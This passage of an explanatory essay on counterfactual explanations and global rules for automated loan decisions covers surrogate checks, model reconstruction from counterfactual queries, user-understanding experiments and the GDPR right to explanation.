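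Suppose a predictor requires an income of £35,000 from employees and £42,000 from self-employed applicants, and the surrogate requires £36,000 from everyone. Incomes are again spread evenly from £10,000 to £60,000 in both groups.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 90% | 10% |
| Agreement between surrogate and predictor | 98% | 88% |
| "£36,000 would have been enough" | True for everyone refused | False for everyone refused |

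Overall agreement is 97%, and about 90% of the counterfactuals pass step 3, but both figures combine two groups with different thresholds. Step 4 shows that £35,000 is enough for employees, and further queries at higher incomes show that self-employed applicants need £42,000. The auditor can add the second threshold to the surrogate. If the rule has to stay short, the auditor can instead state that it applies only to employees and get counterfactuals for everyone else from the predictor.

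Each region needs its own sample. If 300 randomly chosen counterfactuals from a region all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the region's counterfactuals are false. With 30, the limit is about 10%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends publishing this kind of detail with a surrogate, including the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

When a surrogate gives a whole region of counterfactuals, the auditor can sample from it. *ReasonX* draws 10,000 points from such a region, runs the predictor on them and reports the share that get the expected output. In one example from the income data, the share was 99.8%. An auditor who then adds a condition, such as keeping the person's working hours fixed, needs to sample again, because the few failures may all lie in the remaining part of the region. The points are also spread evenly over the region, whereas real people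 may be concentrated in one part of it.

These checks can expose false counterfactuals but not missing ones. For example, a surrogate that approves only applicants with a guarantor agrees with lender A on seven of the eight rows. For the applicant at (1,0,0), it correctly implies that a guarantor would have been enough, but it misses that savings would have been enough too. To find such gaps, the auditor has to search the predictor directly for at least some instances, as CLEAR does when it changes one feature at a time. Adding the counterfactuals found this way to the training data can also improve the surrogate.

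### What a counterfactual adds to an approximate rule

A surrogate entails counterfactuals only about itself, so the redundancy argument does not apply to it. Someone who knows the surrogate perfectly can still learn from a counterfactual from the predictor.

In the income example, suppose we know that the surrogate's threshold is £34,000, that its fidelity is 98%, and that the predictor also has a single threshold. The predictor's threshold must then be either £33,000 or £35,000, but we can't tell which from the surrogate. If we learn that an applicant would still have been refused with £34,000, we can rule out £33,000 and so know the complete rule. With more features and less regular predictors, one counterfactual will rarely give us the complete rule, but it can still correct the surrogate for the person who needs the answer.

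## Building a global explanation out of counterfactuals

A few counterfactuals about one applicant are usually consistent with a huge number of rules. But lenders use rules with a regular form, such as a points system or a decision tree, and nearly all of the consistent rules have no such form. If we know the form, we can often work out the whole rule from a modest number of counterfactuals, sometimes from just one.

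### Recovering a straight boundary

Suppose a lender uses two numerical features, u and v, and a straight line separates refusals from approvals. The lender refuses an applicant at (1,1) and tells her that the nearest point it would have approved is (2,3), measured by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. We can deduce the whole boundary from this:

1. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. This path goes 1 unit in u and 2 units in v, so the boundary has the form u + 2v = c.
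2. The nearest approved point lies on the boundary, so c = 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.
3. The refused applicant scores only 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the lender approves scores of 8 or more.

We can now answer the same question for an applicant at (4,0), who scores 4 and is 4 short of approval. Moving by (1,2) adds 5 to the score, so this applicant needs 0.8 of that move. The nearest approved point is (4.8, 1.6).

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual is enough for any number of features. The result also covers logistic regression, because a threshold on its probability is equivalent to a threshold on a linear score. It depends on four assumptions:

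- The boundary is straight.
- The counterfactual is exactly the nearest one.
- We know which distance the lender used, and that distance is smooth, meaning that the points at a given distance from the applicant form a surface without corners.
- Features can take any numerical value.

Small departures from these assumptions cause errors. If the real boundary were u + 2v = 7.5, the nearest point to (1,1) would be (1.9, 2.8). A lender that only considered whole numbers would still report (2,3), and we would wrongly conclude that applicants need a score of 8.

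The choice of distance matters even more. Wachter and colleagues prefer one that adds up the changes in the features, which isn't smooth. With a plain sum of changes, the nearest approved point to (1,1) is (1, 3.5), because v counts for twice as much as u. From this point we can infer that v has at least as much weight as u, so the boundary could be u + 2v = 8, v = 3.5 or u + v = 4.5. To get approval by changing v alone, the applicant at (4,0) would have to raise it by 2, 3.5 or 0.5 respectively.

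A second counterfactual, from (4,0) to (4,2), gives another point on the line, which is enough to determine it. For n features, Otto and colleagues describe a procedure that normally needs n + 1 counterfactuals. So a distance that produces easily readable explanations, with only one feature changed, also reveals less of the rule with each counterfactual.

Even applicants who see only the lender's decisions can deduce some others. Suppose the lender refuses (1,1) and approves (2,4). The lender must then also approve (3,7), which lies further along the same straight line, because a straight line can cross a straight boundary only once.

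### Reconstructing trees and networks

If the boundary is curved, an exact nearest counterfactual gives its slope at one point, and so a flat approximation to the boundary near that point. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) studied how quickly a copy of the predictor built from these approximations becomes accurate, in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*. When the approved region is smooth and bulges outwards everywhere, the expected share of inputs the copy gets wrong shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of random queries and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes about twice as many queries with three features, but 32 times as many with 11.

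*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method for copying a decision tree exactly by repeatedly querying for the nearest counterfactual *within a given region*. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 or a debt of at most £4,000. Incomes range from £10,000 to £60,000 and debts from £0 to £20,000.

1. Start at the centre of the whole region, with an income of £35,000 and a debt of £10,000. The lender refuses, and the nearest counterfactual is an income of £40,000. Split the region there.
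2. Ask about the part with incomes from £40,000. It contains no counterfactual, so the lender approves everyone in it.
3. Ask about the centre of the other part, with an income of £25,000 and a debt of £10,000. The nearest counterfactual is a debt of £4,000, so split again.
4. Ask about each of the two new parts. Neither contains a counterfactual, so each has a single output.

Five queries give the complete rule. The answer "there is no counterfactual here" is especially useful because it shows that every input in the searched region gets the same output. An ordinary applicant couldn't use this method because lenders don't offer to search a region the applicant chooses.

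In the worst case, the number of queries grows very fast. Five features with ten thresholds each could require 322,101 queries. But in experiments, Khouna and colleagues needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method for trees. Their method also copied random forests exactly, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. They attribute this slower growth to the redundancy that Vidal and colleagues exploited when they turned forests into single trees.

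For neural networks, researchers usually train a surrogate on the counterfactuals instead. The first study of this kind, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020), submitted instances to a network, collected the decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a second network on all of this data. The table gives the second network's fidelity as ranges, which cover different assumptions about what the copier knows and how the explanations are made.

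| Data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87–89% | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit default | 97% | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The last column probably exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals. On the income data, the surrogate trained on decisions alone predicted people's real incomes correctly 76% of the time, about as often as always guessing the lower income band would. The copier also needs realistic instances to submit. When Aïvodji and colleagues drew instances evenly from all possible inputs, fidelity on the income data was only 84–86% after 1,000 queries.

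Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples of approval also shifts the surrogate's boundary too far towards the refused side, because training tends to leave a gap between the surrogate's boundary and the examples, and the counterfactuals are already at the original model's boundary. *DualCF* (2022) corrects this by also obtaining the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives points on both sides. But a lender may explain only refusals, so Dissanayake and Dutta train the surrogate to give each counterfactual a probability of at least one half, with no reward for going higher. With 400 queries and explanations for refusals only, this raised fidelity on four datasets from 89–92% to 94–99%.

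*RECAST* (2026) achieved higher fidelity than this method on the income and reoffending data with only 100 or 150 queries. The predictor was a logistic regression, so one exact Euclidean counterfactual could have been enough. But the experiment used the nearest existing examples as counterfactuals, and these can lie well past the boundary.

Even the surrogates with 99% fidelity are not complete rules. *SoK* (2026), an overview of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes a recent move from approximate copies like these to exact ones.

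#### What this means for trade secrets

Giving out counterfactuals instead of the algorithm is a reasonable way to keep the algorithm secret from an applicant who receives one explanation, unless the rule is linear and the distance function is smooth. It does little to stop someone who can submit hundreds of invented applications.

Monitoring may not help much. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their queries don't depend on earlier answers, so a copier can send them all at once and spread them over several accounts. A company can also put a hidden pattern, or watermark, in its model's outputs to identify copies, but this won't detect a copy that someone uses only in private.

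The most helpful explanations tend to reveal the most about the lender's rule. Wachter and colleagues often favour giving each applicant several different counterfactuals, but doing so improved the copies. A lender can better protect its rule by limiting queries and explaining only refusals, but both measures also hinder honest users. An auditor may need a copy to look for bias, and Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could use one to estimate their chances before applying, since an application might lower their credit score.

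### From contrastive reasons to relevant features

Sometimes we only want to know which features matter. Bassan and colleagues prove a global version of the hitting-set relation between sufficient and contrastive reasons. If we collect the contrastive reasons for *every* instance, the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them is the set of relevant features. Here are the minimal contrastive reasons for lender A, who approves anyone with a guarantor or with both a job and savings.

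| Instance | Decision | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {guarantor}; {job, savings} |
| (0,1,0) | refuse | {job}; {guarantor} |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {savings}; {guarantor} |
| (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | approve | {guarantor} |
| (1,1,0) | approve | {job}; {savings} |
| (1,1,1) | approve | {job, guarantor}; {savings, guarantor} |

Each of the three features appears on its own somewhere in the table, so a hitting set must contain all three. This gives {job, savings, guarantor}, as expected.

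The pairs in the table made no difference to the global explanation, and larger sets never do if every combination of feature values is possible. If changing several features together reverses a decision, changing them one at a time must reverse it at some step, so for some instance, changing one of those features alone reverses the decision.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the collection {1,2}, {2,3,4}, {4,5,6} and give {2,4} as its smallest hitting set. But {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are hitting sets of the same size, and the relevant-feature set is unique, so this can't be the complete collection for any predictor. A complete collection would also have to include some single features.

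The theorem requires reasons from all instances. An auditor who saw only the three approvals in the table's fourth row would conclude that the guarantor is the only feature that matters. A sample of counterfactuals can prove that a feature matters, but not that it is irrelevant.

### Training a readable model on contrastive explanations

Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, turn local explanations into the building blocks of a small decision tree. They start with two altered versions of each training instance. One keeps the network's output while simplifying the instance, and the other changes the output. For example, a network refuses a 27-year-old with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000. It would still refuse with a debt of 20,000, but would approve with a salary of 70,000. The method then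 works as follows:

1. Combine the two versions into a condition, here "debt above 20,000 and salary below 70,000".
2. Round the limits to a fixed grid and add outer limits, so that the condition applies only to fairly similar people.
3. Record which of these conditions each training instance meets. The answers become new yes/no features.
4. Train a decision tree with at most five levels on the new features.

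To test the result, the researchers counted an instance as consistent only if the tree agreed with the network on the instance and reproduced both parts of its explanation.

| Data | Tree trained on the original data | Tree trained on the network's outputs | Tree trained on the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky survey | 31% | 34% | 49% |
| Credit card | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Telescope signals (Magic) | 54% | 56% | 57% |
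| Diabetes | 62% | 65% | 69% |
| Waveform | 13% | 5% | 20% |
| Breast cancer | 19% | 22% | 50% |

The new conditions helped on every dataset, but the scores are still low. On the credit card data, the best tree was consistent with the network for only one instance in 14. For the Magic and diabetes datasets, the explanation method found no versions that changed the output, so those scores come from an easier test.

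These failures were hard to detect from classification accuracy alone. The tree trained on the original sky survey data classified 99% of test objects correctly, but was consistent with the network's explanations for only 31% of them. Adding the altered instances directly to the training data lowered consistency on five of the six datasets, although a similar step had improved CLEAR's local equations.

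The resulting trees are harder to read than their size suggests. In the sky survey tree, each of the four most important conditions sets limits on nine measurements, so a reader has to check all nine to tell whether a condition holds.

### Directions and actions for a whole group

Many people with the same decision may need the same kind of change in different amounts. If the boundary is the straight line u + 2v = 8, the shortest route to approval for every refused applicant is in the direction (1,2). The applicant at (1,1) needs to move by the full (1,2), and the one at (4,0) needs 0.8 of that. A fixed instruction to move by (1,2) would get both approved, but it would move the second applicant further than necessary and leave someone at (0,0) short of the boundary.

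*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) uses this idea for predictors that aren't linear:

1. Take all the refused instances, or those in one group.
2. Generate many random directions and move every instance the same distance along each.
3. Keep the direction that gets the most instances approved. To use more than one, add directions that work for instances the first ones miss.
4. For each instance, find the smallest move along a chosen direction that gets approval.

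Ley and colleagues compared their method with AReS, an earlier method that selects a small set of rules from thousands of candidates, such as "if your salary is below $50,000, raise it above $50,000". Coverage is the share of instances for which an explanation reverses the decision. These are the results for neural networks.

| Data | Coverage, AReS | Coverage, one direction | Coverage, three directions | Time, AReS | Time, one direction |
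|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 51% | 66% | 70% | 101 s | 7 s |
| German credit | 73% | 85% | 90% | 2,712 s | 2 s |
| Credit default | 7% | 98.5% | 100% | 7,984 s | 4 s |
| Home equity credit | 5% | 93% | 95% | 9,999 s | 5 s |

High coverage can require large changes. On the home equity data, the average change along the single direction was equivalent to moving one feature across 43% of its range. The direction alone also doesn't specify how far each person has to move, so each person still needs a local explanation.

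This kind of summary can help people find a bias that individual explanations hide. In a small user study, one model refused women more often, but the men it refused needed more difficult changes to get approved. Seven of the eight participants who used GLOBE-CE correctly described the bias against men, compared with none of the eight who used AReS. On another model, the figures were four with GLOBE-CE and none with AReS.

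Other methods, including GLANCE, look for a small set of actions for a population. They have to balance the number of actions, the effort they take and the number of people they help. Suppose again that a predictor requires £35,000 from employees and £42,000 from self-employed applicants.

| Advice | Refused applicants it works for | Excess income it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| "Earn £35,000" | Employees only | None |
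| "Earn £42,000" | Everyone | £7,000 for employees |
| "Earn £35,000 if employed, £42,000 if self-employed" | Everyone | None |

With one action, the lender has to leave people out or ask too much of some of them. The third row avoids both problems, and it is also the complete rule.

We can shorten a collection of local models in a similar way, as ExplainReduce (2025) does. A simple approach is to test every local model on every instance, keep the one that is accurate for the most instances, and then repeatedly add the model that is accurate for the most remaining instances. In the income example, two local models would be enough, one for each kind of employment. To deduce counterfactuals from the shortened list, we also need to know where each model applies. If a self-employed applicant asks what would have happened had she been an employee, we have to switch from one model to the other.

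### Why one answer may not fit a whole class

A global counterfactual explanation would ideally give the same answer to everyone who gets the same output. Amgoud and Cooper examine when this is possible, using nine requirements, or axioms, that an explanation method might satisfy.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
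| Equivalence | Instances with the same output get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation uses only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | An explanation uses only values that all instances with that output share |
| Novelty | An explanation uses only values that the instance lacks |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the listed values, to anything else, changes the output |
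| Strong validity | No instance with the listed values has the original output |
| Weak validity | Giving the instance the listed values changes its output |

They prove that certain combinations of these axioms pick out five types of counterfactual. *Necessary* reasons consist of present values whose absence would change the output, and *sufficient* reasons consist of values whose presence would change it. The examples below are the smallest reasons of each type for the refused applicant at (1,0,0).

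| Type | Axioms that define it | Reasons for (1,0,0) | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | no guarantor | No |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | no savings; no guarantor | No |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | guarantor; job and savings | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, strong validity | guarantor | No |
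| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, weak validity | savings; guarantor | Yes |

Global necessary reasons are attractive because they are short and apply to everyone with the same output, but they often don't exist. The outing classifier picks the beach whenever it is hot. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. "It is hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach because the classifier never picks the beach in other weather. The mountain has no such reason because its two cases share neither the weather nor the activity.

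Hot weather is still a global sufficient reason against the mountain, and so is a friend who prefers reading. But some changes alter the classifier's choice only locally. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema, and it would have picked the mountain if she had preferred skiing. On a mild day, it would still have picked the cinema after the same change.

Two of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorems concern methods that give the same explanations to everyone with a given output. No such method can always give non-empty explanations if they may use only values that each person already has. The same is true if they may use only values that each person lacks.

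Lender A's refusals cause no difficulty. All three refused applicants lack a guarantor, and getting one would reverse every refusal.

The approvals show why the theorems hold. The lender approves applicants (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), who differ in every feature, so no explanation can use only values that both have. Each feature is either "yes" or "no", so one of them already has any value we might suggest as a change.

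No single change reverses every approval either. Losing the guarantor would reverse three of the five, but it would make no difference at (1,1,0), where the applicant has no guarantor, or at (1,1,1), where a job and savings are enough. The instruction "have no savings and no guarantor" leads to a refusal for everyone, so it is a global sufficient reason, but it violates the novelty axiom because the applicant at (1,0,1) already has no savings.

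The lender could instead divide the approved applicants into groups. Those with a guarantor but not both a job and savings would lose approval if they lost the guarantor. Those with a job and savings but no guarantor would lose it if they lost either the job or the savings. Those with all three would lose it only if they lost the guarantor and at least one of the other two. Each answer fits everyone in its group, but applicants can't find their group without knowing the lender's conditions for approval, which are the complete rule.

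## What to tell people, and how to test that they understand

A complete rule entails its counterfactuals whether or not anybody works them out. Someone who has read "a job and savings, or a guarantor" but can't say whether savings would have changed the result for the applicant at (1,0,0) would still learn something from a counterfactual. We can test whether people make such deductions by giving them an explanation, changing the input, and asking what the predictor would return.

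### The prediction test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose people like those who will receive the explanation in practice, and give it to them.
2. Show them new or altered instances without the outputs.
3. Ask what the predictor would return for each, and allow "can't tell" as an answer.
4. Run the predictor on the same instances and compare.
5. Put the same questions to a similar group that received no explanation.

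Most explanations settle only some cases, so "can't tell" is often the right answer. For lender A's applicant at (1,0,0), a single counterfactual settles only one of the other seven rows, and even the two conjunctive counterfactuals leave two unsettled.

An applicant who knows only about savings may conclude that the lender approves everyone who has them, and so answer "approve" for (0,1,0), a case with no job. Without the "can't tell" option, we couldn't distinguish this mistaken generalization from an unlucky guess.

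Someone who mistakes "savings or a guarantor" for the whole rule gets seven of the eight rows right and fails only at (0,1,0). The test should therefore include pairs of inputs on either side of a boundary, such as savings with and without a job. It should also have equal numbers of approvals and refusals, because Lender A approves five of the eight rows, so always answering "approve" scores 62.5%. With a longer application form, we could choose four of each, and someone guessing at random would get seven or more of the eight right only 3.5% of the time.

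To find out why someone gave a wrong answer, we compare it with the answer that follows from the explanation and with the predictor's actual output.

| What the comparison reveals | What to do |
|---|---|
| The explanation doesn't settle the case | Add information, or make clear what the explanation leaves open |
| The explanation gives the right answer, but the reader didn't deduce it | Simplify the rule, or state the counterfactual outright |
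| The reader deduced correctly, but the predictor returns something else | Correct the explanation |

The same comparison works when a language model explains its own answers. Suppose a lender uses one to judge free-text loan applications, and the model's explanation for a refusal is that a guarantor would have secured the loan. A reader would then expect the model to approve the same application with a guarantor added. If the model still refuses, the explanation was false, and reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped the reader predict the refusal. If the model's answers vary from run to run, we need to run each altered prompt several times.

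### What people learn from local explanations

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran a prediction test with 45 people who imagined they had diabetes. In each of 18 situations, a fictional system recommended a higher or lower insulin dose than usual, based on factors such as planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule with the threshold at which the advice would have changed. The third group saw the advice with two similar past cases, one with the same advice and one with different advice. Everyone then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that decided it.

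The rules helped people pick the deciding factor, but neither rules nor examples significantly improved their predictions. People who saw rules rated their understanding higher than those who saw no explanation. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with prediction accuracy (−0.007).

With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The advice may also have been too easy to guess. Even without an explanation, people picked the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

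In a second experiment, with 45 other people, a third of the system's advice was wrong. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. If an explanation is for a doctor or loan officer who can overrule the system, the test should therefore include wrong advice.

Van der Waa and colleagues also cite Lim and colleagues, who found that rules improved people's understanding of a system, especially rules explaining why it did something rather than why it didn't do something else. One possible reason is that a "why" answer can cover more cases. With ten yes/no features, a sufficient reason that fixes three of them gives the system's output for 128 instances, while a counterfactual in the standard form gives it for only one besides the original.

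People can also combine correct local explanations into a wrong general rule. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to act as private lenders on a loan platform. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default, and coloured cells showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. Participants could load more requests, or invent one and see its predicted risk. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions. In six, they chose which of five bands the predicted risk of a new request fell into. In the other two, they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk.

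The 40 people who took part with a moderator got an average of 2.85 questions right, and the 107 who took part online got 2.66. Random guessing would have averaged 1.86. Participants also rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

| Average self-rated understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
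| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online participants remained confident until they saw their results. Asking people whether they understand an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

Chromik and colleagues also asked six participants to think aloud, which revealed some of the mistakes. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that other features, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some assumed that a feature always pushed the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions. Several couldn't tell whether an unusual case was an exception or part of a pattern.

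SHAP values don't determine the output for a changed input, so these low scores don't show that people are bad at deduction. The scores also don't show how much the explanations helped, because everyone had seen the explanations before the questions.

Rewording a local explanation as a counterfactual may not improve predictions either. Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, ran four experiments, with 731 people in total, in which an app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe to handle. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, for example that a driver would have been over the limit on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations with the same content, for example that he was under the limit because he had eaten.

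When people had to predict the app's decisions in new cases, they were about as accurate with either wording, although they rated the counterfactuals as more helpful. When they made their own decisions, they were more accurate with counterfactuals, but only if the app's decisions were correct. Warren, Byrne and Keane had similarly found earlier that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones and trusted the app more, but could predict its decisions no better.

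Celar also found that people answered more accurately about alcohol than about chemicals, but only when the app's decisions were correct. They may have relied partly on what they already knew about drinking and driving. A test about loans should therefore include cases where the lender's rule is surprising. For example, if a lender prefers applicants with two to four years in their job to those with more, a question about an applicant with ten years would show whether people are using the explanation or their own expectations.

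### Comparing a rule with counterfactuals

None of the people in these experiments received a complete rule, so the results don't show whether counterfactuals are redundant for people who have one. Yet both the insulin system and the loan model could have had a complete rule. Most of the insulin system's rule fits in two lines:

- **Lower dose:** more than one unit of alcohol, more than 17 minutes of exercise, or diarrhoea and nausea.
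- **Higher dose:** less than six hours of sleep, a temperature above 26 °C, or more than slight tension.

It would need another line for cases where these factors conflict. The loan model used five features with two possible values each, one with three and one with four. That makes 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 possible inputs, few enough to list in a table.

To test redundancy, we could give one group the rule, another group a few counterfactuals, and a third group both, then ask everyone about the same changed inputs. If counterfactuals are redundant for people like these, the group with only the rule should do as well as the group with both. We should also time them, because a counterfactual may save work even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

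The groups would have to be much larger than in the insulin experiment. If 80% of people pass with the rule alone and 90% pass with the rule and counterfactuals, we would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the test with longer rules would show how long a rule has to be before counterfactuals start to help.

### What the law requires

The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company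 had refused her because an assessment found the opposite.

A Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data would have received the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. This comes close to asking for a complete rule, from which she could have deduced counterfactuals.

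The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't avoid this duty by saying its system is complex.

The Vienna court may accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, but a single counterfactual may not be enough. If a lender considers both income and sex, "you would have got the loan with £15,000 more income" doesn't reveal that the lender considered sex.

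The judgment also does not rule out a global explanation, since the Court objected only to complex formulas. A rule as short as lender A's, together with the applicant's own details, would probably be concise and intelligible enough, although the Court did not consider such a case.

The words "actually applied" could cause problems for companies that rely on surrogates. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual result if that result differed from what it had told the customer. By the same reasoning, an explanation taken from a surrogate could be inadequate if the surrogate and the predictor disagree about the person.

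According to the Court, the right exists mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The prediction test covers only part of this. We could also show people a refusal based on a wrong record, for example one that leaves out their savings, and see whether they find the mistake. They can't find it from the rule alone, but an applicant can ask for the record as well as the explanation, because the Court treats access to one's own data as a separate right under the same article.

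A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found that the GDPR rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access in such cases. An authority might therefore examine the complete rule while the person receives only part of it. Giving people counterfactuals may not keep the rule secret, however, since they can sometimes reconstruct it from them.

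Other laws require different kinds of explanation. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires public bodies that use an algorithm to make a decision about someone to disclose, on request, the rules that define the algorithm and its main characteristics, including the parameters applied to the person's case and, where appropriate, their weights. This is closer to a global rule together with its application to one person. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, but only for certain high-risk systems and only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and a low credit score doesn't count as one.

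### Choosing an explanation for each audience

| Audience | What to provide | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Their recorded data and relevant counterfactuals, plus the rule if it is short | They confidently mispredict the decision on a changed version of their application, or miss an error in their record |
| Auditor | The complete rule and permission to query the predictor, with counterfactuals as checks | The predictor's output differs from the rule's, or the auditor mispredicts the effect of changing one feature, such as sex |
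| Developer | The rule, a set of counterfactuals and access to the model's internals | A correction changes outputs that the developer expected to stay the same, or leaves the original fault in place |

When a lender refuses someone a loan, a counterfactual can correct the belief that made the refusal surprising. A short rule is worth adding because it also covers changes the lender didn't think to mention, such as gaining savings but losing a job. If the rule is too long to use, the lender can give several counterfactuals, say what must stay the same for each to hold, and list the data that affected the decision. Applicants who act on this information also need to consider what else would change in their lives.

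An auditor has to consider people who haven't complained, or who don't know that the lender treated them differently. Counterfactuals that the lender chooses are not enough, because they can all be true and still hide a bias. If no usable complete rule exists, the auditor can use a surrogate, but needs to test its counterfactuals separately for each group of applicants. Even with a complete rule, it is worth querying the predictor the lender uses, in case the lender has updated it since publishing the rule.

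A developer can use the rule to look for unwanted behaviour across all inputs, and counterfactuals as test cases to rerun after every update. If a lender's model should ignore car ownership, the developer can test it with pairs of applications that differ only in that answer. To find out what retraining the model or deleting one of its units would do, the developer has to make the change in a copy of the model and rerun the tests.
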